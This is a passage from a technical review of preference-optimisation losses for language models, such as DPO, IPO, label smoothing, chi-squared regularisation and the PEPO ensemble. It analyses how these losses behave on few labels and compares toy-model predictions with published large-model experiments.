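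The analysis of repeated rounds assumes exact preferences and a fully trained policy in every round. A real pipeline runs a few rounds, each with a limited number of new labels and an optimiser that stops early. Stopping early slows the drift towards a single response, but sampled labels may speed it up. A response that wins a few comparisons by luck becomes more likely to appear in the next round, while one that loses by luck may not appear again, which would leave the error uncorrected.

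## Changes to the loss that keep it stable on few labels

On a small dataset, the DPO loss pushes some margins towards infinity and does not determine the probability of responses that were never compared. IPO addresses the first problem by giving every label a finite target margin. Other changes to the loss bound the margin differently, use a better estimate of the preference than a yes-or-no label, keep probability on responses known to be reasonable, or discount responses about which the data contain little information. A small example shows how much effect each change has. It has a tabular policy with three responses (a, b and c), a uniform reference model and one label preferring a over b. The response c has not been compared with anything.

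### Label smoothing

Mitchell, a co-inventor of DPO, proposed label smoothing for it in a 2023 note, under the name conservative DPO. The developer assumes that a share ε of the labels are wrong, and counts each label as 1 − ε of a vote for the chosen response and ε of a vote for the rejected one:

−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh).

This loss is lowest where σ(βh) = 1 − ε. A single label therefore gives a margin of h = logit(1 − ε)/β, where logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), so β again affects the final policy.

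A finite margin can still be very large. With ε = 0.1 the margin is 2.2/β, which at β = 0.1 means odds of about 3.5 billion to one in favour of a. IPO's target at the same β gives odds of 148 to one. A developer would have to set ε to 0.38 to match IPO on a single label.

Smoothing at ε = 0.1 is also too weak to offset the noise when each pair has only one label. If 80% of people prefer the better response in every pair, fitting one label per pair with ε = 0.1 gives an expected population loss of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the untrained model. Training lowers the expected loss only if ε is above about 0.17. A real network may need less smoothing because it pools labels across prompts.

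Like IPO, label smoothing gives the same margin for one label as for a hundred unanimous ones. It also leaves c's probability undetermined, because the loss still depends only on the margin between a and b.

### Correcting for flipped labels

With plenty of labels, smoothing biases the fit. When 80% of people prefer a, the margin settles at 1.05/β instead of DPO's 1.39/β. If annotators flip a tenth of their labels at random, only 74% of the recorded labels favour a, which already shrinks the margin, and smoothing shrinks it further to 0.81/β.

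Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct in the opposite direction. With ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) for the logistic loss, their loss on one label is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(βh) − ε ℓ(−βh)] / (1 − 2ε).

The average of this loss over random flips equals the DPO loss on the unflipped label, because the terms from wrong labels cancel. But the loss on a single label has no lower bound. As the margin grows, ℓ(βh) shrinks to zero while ℓ(−βh) grows in proportion to βh, so the loss falls towards minus infinity.

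The margin also diverges much faster than under DPO. The gradient of the DPO loss shrinks as the margin grows, but the corrected loss keeps a constant slope. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, gradient descent on the corrected loss raises the margin to about 252 by t = 1,000, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Under DPO, the margin reaches 7.6 by the same point.

The table gives the value of β times the margin that minimises each loss, with ε = 0.1. The next part describes the remedy in the last column.

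| Labels favouring a | DPO | Label smoothing | Noise correction | Pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 2.2 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 0.92 |
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 2.2 | infinite | 1.79 |
| 19 of 20 | 2.94 | 1.82 | infinite | 2.30 |
| 100 of 100 | infinite | 2.2 | infinite | 4.62 |

The loss corrected for flipped labels can diverge even when the labels disagree. It has no finite minimiser once the share of labels favouring one response reaches 1 − ε, where ε is the assumed flip rate. With ten labels on a pair, a true preference of 80% and a tenth of labels flipped, the corrected loss has no finite minimiser in 22% of samples, compared with 5% for DPO.

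The correction can still be right on average, but so is the empirical DPO loss when no labels are flipped, and its minimiser is still infinite. Chowdhury and co-authors prove an error bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in their parameters up to the normaliser. They also found the correction more robust than DPO on film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogues with noisy labels, though those runs, like all training runs, stopped at finite margins. The correction suits a developer who has many labels and a known flip rate, but it makes the few-label problem worse.

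### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the yes-or-no record with an estimated probability q that people prefer a. The loss is then the population loss with q in place of the exact preference, and it is smallest at a margin of logit(q)/β.

Even when q is estimated from several annotators per pair, the margin can still be infinite. With five annotators and a true preference of 80%, a third of panels are unanimous, which makes q 0 or 1. An old statistical remedy is to add one imaginary vote for each side, so that q = (k + 1)/(n + 2) when k of n annotators choose a. These pseudo-counts give a margin of 0.69/β after one label and 4.62/β after a hundred unanimous ones. Unlike IPO and label smoothing, they let the policy move further as evidence accumulates. With one label per pair and a true preference of 80%, they also reduce the expected population loss to 0.627, almost the lowest that any fixed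 margin can reach.

The drawback of pseudo-counts is that they require a separate label count for each pair. When each pair has a single label, they are equivalent to label smoothing with ε = 1/3.

A reward model can supply soft labels q where annotators are scarce. It pools evidence from similar prompts, so two pairs with one label each can receive different values of q. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's iterative data smoothing applies the same idea to reward models, softening the labels with the model's own predictions as it trains.

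### Distilling a reward model

The reward distillation of Fisch and colleagues uses the reward model's scores directly. For any two responses, its loss is

(r(y) − r(y′) − βh(y, y′))²,

where r is the trained reward. On one labelled pair the minimum lies at a margin of (r(a) − r(b))/β, which is the margin that soft labels from the same reward model would give.

Distillation can train on pairs that include c, because it needs no preference labels for them and the reward model can score a against c as easily as a against b. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, the minimiser is the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective for that reward. In their experiments, though, they reused the labelled pairs, which leaves uncompared responses as unconstrained as they are under DPO. The reward model can also be wrong about c, since nobody compared c with another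 response.

One proposal guards against a bad reward model by training the policy against several. The ideal policy maximises its smallest improvement over the reference model, measured across all the plausible reward models. In practice, training moves the policy towards the reward model that currently fits it best, and an extra penalty keeps it close to the reference model.

For the tests on length-skewed summaries, the ensemble had five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The ensemble generally did best when the shorter summary won at least half the comparisons. This was the hard case because the "oracle" reward model used to evaluate the results favoured longer summaries. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, a single distilled reward model did best.

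The ensemble worked because its designers knew which bias to vary across the reward models. When the data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model that favoured long ones. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no improvement.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the effect was small. A Gemini judge preferred the ensemble's responses to the starting model's 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a single distilled reward model and 64.2% for DPO. The single distilled model won and lost equally often against DPO.

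### Adding a supervised term

None of the losses so far determines c's probability when the only pair is a and b. A supervised term can, because it rewards the absolute probability of chosen responses instead of a ratio. Developers use the same name for several versions of this term, which lead to very different policies. The next table gives the single-label minimiser of the DPO loss at β = 1 plus a supervised loss with weight 0.1.

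| Responses in the supervised term | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred response only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both responses in the pair | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Samples from the reference model | 65% | 2% | 33% |

If the added term uses only the preferred response, the policy can no longer move its probability to c. But both terms of the loss now push towards a policy that always gives a, so the margin is still infinite at every β. This version keeps good responses from losing probability, but it doesn't keep the policy near the reference model.

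Using samples from the reference model for the supervised term works much better. The term then equals γ KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant, where γ is its weight. This "forward" KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, and it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference model can produce. Setting the derivative for c's parameter to zero gives π(c) = π_ref(c), so the uncompared response keeps its original probability and training only moves probability from b to a.

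Fisch and colleagues call DPO with this penalty "pessimistic DPO". They analyse an approximation that computes the penalty on the two labelled responses, and find an optimal margin of log(α − 1)/β, where α = β/γ. Label smoothing with ε = γ/β gives the same margin.

For whole responses, the exact penalty is much weaker than the approximation. If b starts with a probability of 10^−50, making it even less likely adds almost nothing to the forward KL. In the tabular model with β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the optimal margin is then at least 117. The penalty still keeps the policy close to the reference model overall, but it no longer bounds the margin between two rare responses. In the skewed summarisation tests, pessimistic DPO did no better than the distillation methods.

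Huang and colleagues prove that the reference-sample version can still fail when the policy class is restricted. In their example with two indistinguishable rare responses, the two candidate policies are mirror images and give equal probability to the reference model's common responses, so the supervised term cannot help choose between them. A blend of the two would score better, but existing guarantees assume that the policy class contains such blends, which is unrealistic for language models.

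Jian and colleagues combine the supervised and preference losses in a bilevel method, where supervised training solves an inner problem and the preference loss works from its solution. They add a penalty to the preference loss when the rejected response has a larger log-probability gradient than the preferred one, the only case in which the preferred response can lose probability. They report better results than DPO on reasoning and summarisation. The penalty controls the direction of training steps but does not give the margin a finite target.

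### Separate values of β

Yan and colleagues slow the fall of rejected responses by splitting β in two. Their Flex-DPO gives the preferred response a strength β₊ and the rejected response a strength β₋:

−log σ(β₊ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β₋ log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

The expression inside σ equals β₋h + (β₊ − β₋) log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)). When β₋ is below β₊, the second term adds a reward for raising the preferred response's probability to the usual margin h. If both responses become less likely by the same factor, the DPO loss does not change, but the Flex-DPO loss rises.

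Setting β₋ below β₊ can stop a preferred response from losing probability. After one small step, the response's log-probability changes in proportion to β₊|g(y_w)|² − β₋ g(y_w) · g(y_l), where g is the gradient of a response's log-probability. In the bag-of-words example, setting β₋ below 70% of β₊ would reverse the fall in the probability of "the cat sat" at a margin of 5.

On a single label in the tabular model, the minimiser still gives b zero probability for any positive β₋. Flex-DPO changes how training approaches that minimiser and, when β₋ is below β₊, lowers c's probability in the process. Choosing a different β for each pair has the same limitation as long as the loss stays logistic, because the loss is still minimised at an infinite margin for every positive β.

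Yan and colleagues tested Flex-DPO on Baichuan2 models. On poems with strict formats, they fixed β₊ at 0.1 and lowered β₋. Performance stopped improving consistently once β₋ was below about 0.08, and they warn that very small values bring the method close to supervised training and harm generalisation. On the mathematics tests, Flex-DPO outperformed DPO, IPO and SLiC. That comparison used on-policy pairs in a short run, so it supports the claim that Flex-DPO slows the fall in rejected responses' likelihood better than it supports any claim about where training converges.

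### Chi-squared regularisation

Using a supervised term assumes that every response in it is worth keeping. Huang and colleagues instead penalise raising any response's probability far above its reference value. They argue that the data contain few examples of such a response, so its estimated reward is unreliable.

They add a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. With z = π(y)/π_ref(y), the chi-squared part averages ½(z − 1)² over the reference model's responses, and the KL part averages z log z. The derivative of the sum is

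φ(z) = z + log z,

which they call the link function. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty puts φ(z) where DPO has log z. The loss on one label becomes −log σ(β[φ(z_w) − φ(z_l)]), and the code needs a one-line change. They keep the KL part because the chi-squared penalty alone can make the optimal probability of a response exactly zero, and the formula that recovers rewards from the policy then breaks down.

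The extra z matters only for responses that training makes much more likely. If rewards differ by at most R, the KL-regularised optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Adding the chi-squared term lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

In the same example, which has a safe response, a poor one and two rare ones, the fitted policy again treats the worthless rare response as if it were the excellent one.

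| β | Worthless response, DPO | Worthless response, chi-squared | Average true reward, DPO | Average true reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 5.1% | 0.002 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 2.9% | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 1.7% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.31 | 0.28 |

At large β the new loss does slightly worse than DPO, because its penalty is stronger at the same setting. But a developer can lower β enough to move probability away from the poor response without putting all of it on the worthless one. At β = 0.1, the new loss raises the safe response's probability from 50% to 93%, while DPO lowers it to 40%.

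With a single label, φ(z_l) falls without limit as b's probability goes to zero, so the margin can still become infinite and the minimiser gives b zero probability. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues clip the difference in the loss to between −2R and 2R, so the gradient is zero outside that range. With two equally likely responses, R = 1 and β = 1, the preferred response's probability stops rising at 74%. With R = 10 and β = 0.1, clipping takes effect only at a log-odds of nearly 200, so it places practically no limit on the probability.

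The single-policy guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the compared responses. Choosing the best β also requires knowing the coverage coefficient in advance; otherwise, the error bound scales with the coefficient itself instead of its square root. The guarantee does not extend beyond the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee for general preferences, even if the developer has narrowed the possible preferences down to two candidates.

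They tested the loss on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
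| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With a sensible β and a single pass, the two losses perform within the margin of error of each other. The chi-squared loss tolerates bad settings much better, but it also degrades with long training. At β = 0.05, it lost more than eight points between the first and fourth passes.

### Agreement between models trained on separate data

The chi-squared penalty treats reward estimates as uncertain for responses that are rare under the reference model. This can be misleading when another model wrote the data. Barla and colleagues built a three-response example in which the best response made up 93% of the data but had a reference probability of only 0.025%. The chi-squared loss treated that response's high reward estimate as unreliable, despite the ample data behind it, and selected a worse response.

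Their own method, PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), instead uses disagreement between policies. It splits the preference data into L disjoint subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. It then rescales each policy's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the prompt, and gives each response a final probability proportional to the lowest rescaled value. A response therefore stays unlikely if one policy gives it a high probability but another gives it a low one.

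In the example with two rare responses, suppose two ensemble members at β = 0.1 each rate a different one as excellent and give it 60% probability. Taking the minimum across the members removes both of these responses and leaves 99% on the safe response. If both members wrongly rate the same response as excellent, the ensemble repeats the error. Because the members start from the same network, they may well share errors that come from that network rather than from the sample.

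The single-label test shows another gap in PEPO. Only one member trains on the label, and if it trains to convergence it gives b zero probability. The minimum across members is then also zero, whatever probabilities the others assign. Because one member can lower a response's probability on its own but cannot raise it, PEPO limits unjustified gains in probability much better than unjustified losses.

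In their theory, Barla and colleagues keep the members' margins finite by restricting the policies to a bounded range of implied rewards and shifting the margin inside the logistic function by an amount that depends on how many labels each pair has. In their language model experiments, they use a constant shift of 0.1, which leaves the minimiser infinite. They found that varying the shift had little effect, and they regard the minimum over members as the main safeguard.

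For a tabular policy with Bradley–Terry preferences, they prove that with high probability the policy's shortfall is at most of the order of

√(C e^R X A² / N),

ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of R. Here C is the coverage coefficient of the policy to be matched, R the largest reward, X the number of prompts, A the number of possible responses and N the number of labels. The developer needs to know neither C nor the distribution that produced the data. But A² makes the bound useless for free text, where the number of possible responses is astronomical. The proof also needs about 3.5 log(XA²/δ) members for a failure probability of δ. That comes to 19 members for one prompt with three responses, while the experiments used two to four.

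The experiments used UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of other models, so the chi-squared guarantee does not apply. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes over the data and then dropped sharply. PEPO's rose and levelled off with three ensemble members for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr and Mistral models. The table gives each method's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts at its best pass.

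| Model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Barla and colleagues also report good performance for PEPO on Yi-34B. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because each result comes from one random seed and the quoted errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points cover only the variation between prompts. Each of the L ensemble members also sees only 1/L of the data, so it takes fewer gradient steps per pass than DPO does, which may explain some of the delay in over-optimisation. Adding members can lower performance because each then has fewer labels. On Zephyr and Mistral, performance fell when the ensemble grew beyond two members.

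Training an ensemble takes few resources because the members share one frozen network and differ only in small adapters, which add about 0.5–1.5% to the parameters. Generating text takes more. The exact method draws a whole response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others. As training went on, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and evaluating a model took about 80 hours on one GPU. The reported results therefore use an approximation that takes the minimum at each token, which cut evaluation time to about 1.25 hours. Both methods need all the members to run together, so a developer cannot use the ensemble as the starting checkpoint for another stage of training.

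## Do the toy-model results hold for large language models?

Unlike the toy models, large language models are not trained to the minimum of their loss and do not have a separate parameter for each response. How far their margins grow depends on features that the toy models leave out, some of which limit the growth while others increase it.

### What the toy models leave out

The most obvious difference is that large language models are trained with far fewer updates than the toy models. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues trained on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback in batches of 128. One pass takes 478 steps and uses each label once, at a learning rate of at most 10^−6. Azar and colleagues' toy runs used each label about 54,000 times at a learning rate of 0.01. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after developers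 had worked out the right data and settings, specifically "surprisingly low learning rates". Short runs at low learning rates keep margins finite and end while β still affects their size.

Long responses have the opposite effect, because the margin adds up over tokens. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses are each 300 tokens long, and training raises the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.05 and lowers that of every rejected token by the same amount. Each token's probability changes by about 5%, but the margin grows to 30, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about ten trillion. At β = 0.1, the pair's gradient shrinks to 9% of its initial size.

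Sharing parameters between prompts can either limit the margins or increase them. If labels on similar prompts conflict, the network cannot fit them all and the margins stay small. But if the chosen responses tend to share a feature, such as length, training pushes the model towards it. Thousands of labels seen once each can then have the same effect on that feature as one label seen thousands of times.

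A three-response model also has at most one or two responses that were never compared, whereas nearly all of a language model's possible responses were never compared. A toy model can therefore show errors in a margin much more easily than it can show what happens to the probability of uncompared responses.

### What IPO's target means when code averages over tokens

Some code changes the IPO loss itself. The 2024 version of the *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's popular open-source training library, states that the library's IPO loss averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, while its DPO loss sums them. The documentation attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but the paper's derivation treats a response as a single action with a single probability, which corresponds to the sum.

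If both responses have n tokens, the averaged margin is h/n, so a target of 1/(2β) for the averaged margin means a target of n/(2β) for the ordinary margin h. With 300-token responses and β = 0.1, the target for h is 1,500 instead of 5, the same target the original IPO loss would have with β ≈ 0.00033. A training run of ordinary length is unlikely to get near that target, so the cap that distinguishes IPO from DPO may never take effect.

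When lengths differ, averaging also changes which policy is optimal. Write n(y) for the length of y and g(y) for its win rate. A policy that meets every target on average has

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(n(y) · (g(y)/β + c)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. In the original solution, c multiplies every response's probability by the same factor. Here length multiplies it too. A long response with a win rate above −βc gains more than an equally good short one, and a long response below that threshold loses more.

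There is still a reasonable case for averaging. Pietquin, Geist and their co-authors at the AI company Cohere (2024) point out that a summed log-likelihood depends on length, whereas supervised training usually averages over tokens. Without averaging, a pair of long responses reaches IPO's target after a much smaller change per token than a pair of short ones.

Developers now average over tokens in DPO as well. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026), for example, reports training OLMo2-1B with length-normalised DPO for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs. It cites earlier evidence that this version performs better and reduces the bias towards long responses. The chosen response in each pair always came from the larger of two models, and nobody judged the responses.

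Averaging makes published values of β hard to compare. SimPO, a logistic loss that averages over tokens and drops the reference model, did best at β = 1 when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat data. DPO did best at 0.003. If responses run to about 300 tokens, SimPO's value amounts to 0.0033 per unit of summed log-probability, so the two settings are nearly the same. (Gorbatovski and colleagues did not average in IPO, so their IPO target applies to the whole response.)

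### Over-optimisation within a single pass

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues ran the first large test of the toy-model predictions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β, for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

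β worked. Under all three losses, the KL divergence from the reference model at the end of training depended clearly on β, contrary to what the limit of the DPO loss would suggest. Quality followed a hump. As β fell and the models moved further away, win rates rose and then dropped. Many runs with small β were at their best after a quarter of the pass, or about 180 steps, and got worse from then on.

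The hump has the same form that earlier researchers had found for reinforcement learning against a reward model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, quality follows

R = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). This formula halved the error of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the data establish the hump better than they establish the formula.

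IPO reached lower divergences than DPO at the same β and over-optimised less. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline with IPO. But IPO regularises more strongly than DPO at the same β, by a factor of about two when preferences are almost evenly split and IPO uses this paper's target of 1/β. Some of the IPO runs may not have reached a high enough divergence to show a decline.

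At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did, and it began to decline almost at once. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues regressed the log-probability ratio between the trained and reference models on response length, length explained more of the variation for smaller models and under strong regularisation. That fits the idea that a network with little room to change first learns the simplest feature shared by the chosen responses. Correcting for length did not remove the hump, so length is only one such feature.

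A falling probability for chosen responses was a poor warning sign in these runs. Win rates rose during the early part of the fall and dropped only later. The developers had fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble its own output. The average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the reference model's output is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the model has changed. The chosen responses must therefore lose probability on average whenever training changes the model much.

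Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for the cause in a toy model of their own. A small recurrent network makes three choices in a row, with three options each time, which gives 27 possible sequences. Unlike a tabular policy, the network shares parameters between sequences. It learns first from three demonstrations and then from a single preference between two of them. DPO, SLiC and, despite its finite target, IPO all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the preference data at each β tested (0.01, 0.1 and 0.5). Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results.

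The paper also gives a three-response example with the two contradictory labels that Azar and colleagues print, a over b and b over a. The example shows that the loss does not determine the probability of c, which matches the algebra but not the result that Azar and colleagues report.

### IPO on the model's own responses

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, tested a version of IPO that draws both responses from the current model at every step. Its stationary policy satisfies

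π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the win rate of y against π itself. This is a Nash equilibrium: a policy that cannot do better by changing while its opponent plays the same policy, if each side pays a KL penalty for leaving the reference model.

In one experiment, a 770-million-parameter model was trained on summarisation for up to 30,000 steps. After tuning, a PaLM 2 judge preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across seeds. Online IPO beat online SLiC by the same margin.

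This is the best result for IPO on a language model, but it provides little evidence about sampled labels. A separate preference model with 3 billion parameters supplied a probability for every pair, and the loss weighted the two possible labels by that probability. In effect, the policy trained on that model's exact preferences. IPO's advantage must have come from something other than its handling of sampled labels, perhaps its better-behaved loss or a reward that does not assume Bradley–Terry.

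The sweep over β is relevant to the toy results. The best value was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. The two losses performed similarly at small β, but IPO's score fell much faster than DPO's at large β, as one would expect if IPO regularises more strongly at the same β.

Online IPO took longer to reach its best performance when regularisation was stronger (larger β), which fits the toy-model results less well. In a tabular model, gradient descent on the IPO loss reaches its target equally fast at every β, or faster at large β if the code multiplies the loss by β, as the code for the online experiments did. The comparison isn't exact, because a judge assessed performance in those experiments and the training data changed with the policy.

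### A comparison with every loss tuned

In a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses and tuned the settings for each. For both DPO and IPO, they tried at least six values of β, combined with three learning rates on Llama models and four on the others. They trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, then made one pass over the preference pairs. The table gives the best settings and scores.

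| Model and task | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO | Before | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.005 | 35.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3B, chat | 0.01 | 0.001 | 5.0% | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 8B, chat | 0.003 | 0.001 | 10.3% | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.05 | 22.2% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.005 | 24.0% | 32.8% | 32.3% |

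The summary scores are win rates against reference summaries, the chat scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics scores are average success rates on six tests with checkable answers. The largest gap between DPO and IPO is IPO's 1.4-point lead on the 8B chat model, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8. On ArenaHard, a set of harder prompts, the same two models scored 19.0% and 19.1%. Mistral 7B did best at β = 0.005 with DPO and 0.001 with IPO, and IPO had the highest length-adjusted score of all eight losses.

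The tuned values of β suggest why DPO and IPO came out so close. For the 8B chat model, IPO with β = 0.001 has a target margin of 500. Its gradient on a pair shrinks to 80% of its initial size at a margin of 100 and to 60% at 200. For DPO with β = 0.003, the figures are 85% and 71%. Tuning has therefore made the two losses nearly the same, and the difference between IPO's finite target and DPO's infinite one would matter much only at margins of several hundred.

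The cap was more likely to affect the mathematics results, because IPO's target margin for the 7B model was only 10. The scores were still almost equal.

In every row, IPO's best β is 2 to 10 times lower than DPO's. A lower β is expected, because with exact preferences near an even split, the two losses match when IPO's β is a quarter of DPO's. The grid of values was too coarse to test that ratio. On the 8B chat model, both losses did best at the highest learning rate tried, and IPO's best β was the second lowest on its grid, so the true optimum may lie outside the range tested.

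Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, once tuned, the other losses do about as well as DPO or worse. On the larger models, performance depended on whether the loss compares the scores of the chosen and rejected responses or treats them separately. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (a loss based on the odds of generating a response) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise, and push the chosen score up and the rejected score down independently. On the 8B chat model, the pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points higher than the pointwise ones, and the worst pairwise loss beat the best pointwise loss. The average gap on the 3B model was 0.5 points.

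Pointwise losses did worse than pairwise losses, which fits poorly with one lesson of the toy models. A pairwise loss does not change if both scores rise or fall by the same amount, and this lets a preferred response lose probability. Pointwise losses remove that freedom, so they should have been safer.

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that some prompts have higher average scores than others, and that a network trained with a pointwise loss uses some of its capacity to level these averages, which does not improve the ranking. To test this, they trained networks with one to eight hidden units on artificial pairs, with the scores for half the prompts shifted upwards. Pairwise losses ranked new pairs better at three hidden units, but the gap disappeared in larger networks. Without the shift, all the losses did equally well. The labels had almost no noise, so the experiment does not show which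 kind of loss works better with sampled preferences.

β mattered more than most choices of loss. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β. Adding one and tuning it raised their win rates on summaries by 7.0 and 43.4 points, while the four tuned pairwise losses were within 1.4 points of each other. The paper's plots of quality against KL divergence tell a similar story. At large β, losses with a reference model, including DPO and IPO, stay close to it. On the 8B chat model the pairwise losses reached higher scores, though with overlapping confidence intervals.

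### Passes over the data and labels per pair

Besides keeping margins small, training for a single pass means that every batch contains new labels. As long as the labels are new, the average gradient is the gradient of the population loss, just as it would be if the developer knew the exact preferences. A misleading label adds noise to one step, and later labels tend to cancel it. The gap between exact preferences and sampled labels can build up only when the model is trained on the same labels again.

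The decline that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues observed within a single pass must therefore have another cause. The loss is a poor measure of what the model writes, and more exact preferences for the same pairs would not have helped much.

Later passes over the data could cause the damage that the toy models describe. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs, DPO's win rate fell with further passes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on a dataset of people's choices among four responses. It kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which was generally the one after the first pass. In Barla and colleagues' experiments, DPO improved for a few passes before it collapsed.

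None of this evidence isolates the effect of repeating labels, because more passes also mean more steps. A control with equal steps would compare four passes over a quarter of the data with one pass over all of it. If the toy-model account is right, the run that repeats its labels should do worse, and the gap should be smaller under IPO with a target that training can reach.

Work on very small datasets gives only weak evidence. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model to write sonnets and scored the overlap with the real text on a scale of 0 to 100. With 97 pairs, DPO was best after two passes over the data and added 0.19 points. With 65 pairs from prompts that supervised training had not used, it was best after four passes and added 0.28 points. With 325 pairs built from 65 prompts, it added nothing. Pairing the same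 prompts with more rejected responses evidently did not substitute for new prompts, but gains this small would be hard to tell from chance.

Barla and colleagues varied the number of labels in a toy problem with 20 answers, but compared ensemble sizes rather than losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of supervised data from about 2,000 to 208,000 examples, but did not vary the preference data. They found that 5–10% of the supervised data was enough to reach at least 95% of the final score.

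No published experiment appears to vary the number of labels per pair on a language model while holding everything else fixed, although the argument between DPO and IPO depends on that number. MultiPref and HelpSteer3 have several judgements per pair, so a developer could train once on a single randomly drawn vote, once on the majority and once on the share of votes. In a single pass, the single votes and the vote shares should give similar results, since they have the same average gradient. Over many passes, training on single votes should push DPO's margins much further apart than training on vote shares.

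### Which predictions survive

The table sorts the main toy predictions by how they have fared on language models.

| Toy prediction | Result on language models |
|---|---|
| At equal β, IPO stays closer to the reference model than DPO | Confirmed |
| In a run of fixed length, β affects how far DPO moves | Confirmed |
| A finite target does not fix the probability of uncompared responses | Confirmed |
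| DPO ignores β when labels are unanimous | Weakened: true of the limit, but ordinary runs stop long before it |
| IPO is more stable than DPO | Weakened: some runs show it, but tuned scores are about equal |
| With one label per pair, longer training keeps improving the average response | Contradicted: win rates peak and then fall |
| Stronger regularisation does not slow IPO down | Contradicted in one online experiment |
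| More labels per pair make DPO's margins finite | Untested |
| Preference cycles make repeated rounds oscillate | Untested |

The toy model's result in the sixth row is too optimistic. The model has only two responses, so any probability that one loses must go to the other. In a language model, that probability can go to responses outside the pair, and the damage starts while every label is still new.

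### Does tuning hide the flaw?

The tuned comparison reports only the best of 18 or more runs for each loss, so it may not reflect the results of developers who can't tune as much. The study used about 651 GPU-days in total, more than most developers have. DPO did best at β = 0.003 for the 8B chat model, but a β of 0.005 was far too low for Huang and colleagues' 1B summarisation model, even in a single training pass. Copying a value of β from one project to another could therefore ruin the model.

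Library defaults would not have led to the best settings either. Hugging Face gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range of β for DPO, at least ten times the best values for chat in the tuned comparison. In the study of online DPO, the best value was 5, with a learning rate a hundred times that of the tuned comparison and about sixty times as many steps. Training for more steps at a higher learning rate plausibly needs a larger β, as it does in the tabular model, but the two studies also differ in many other ways.

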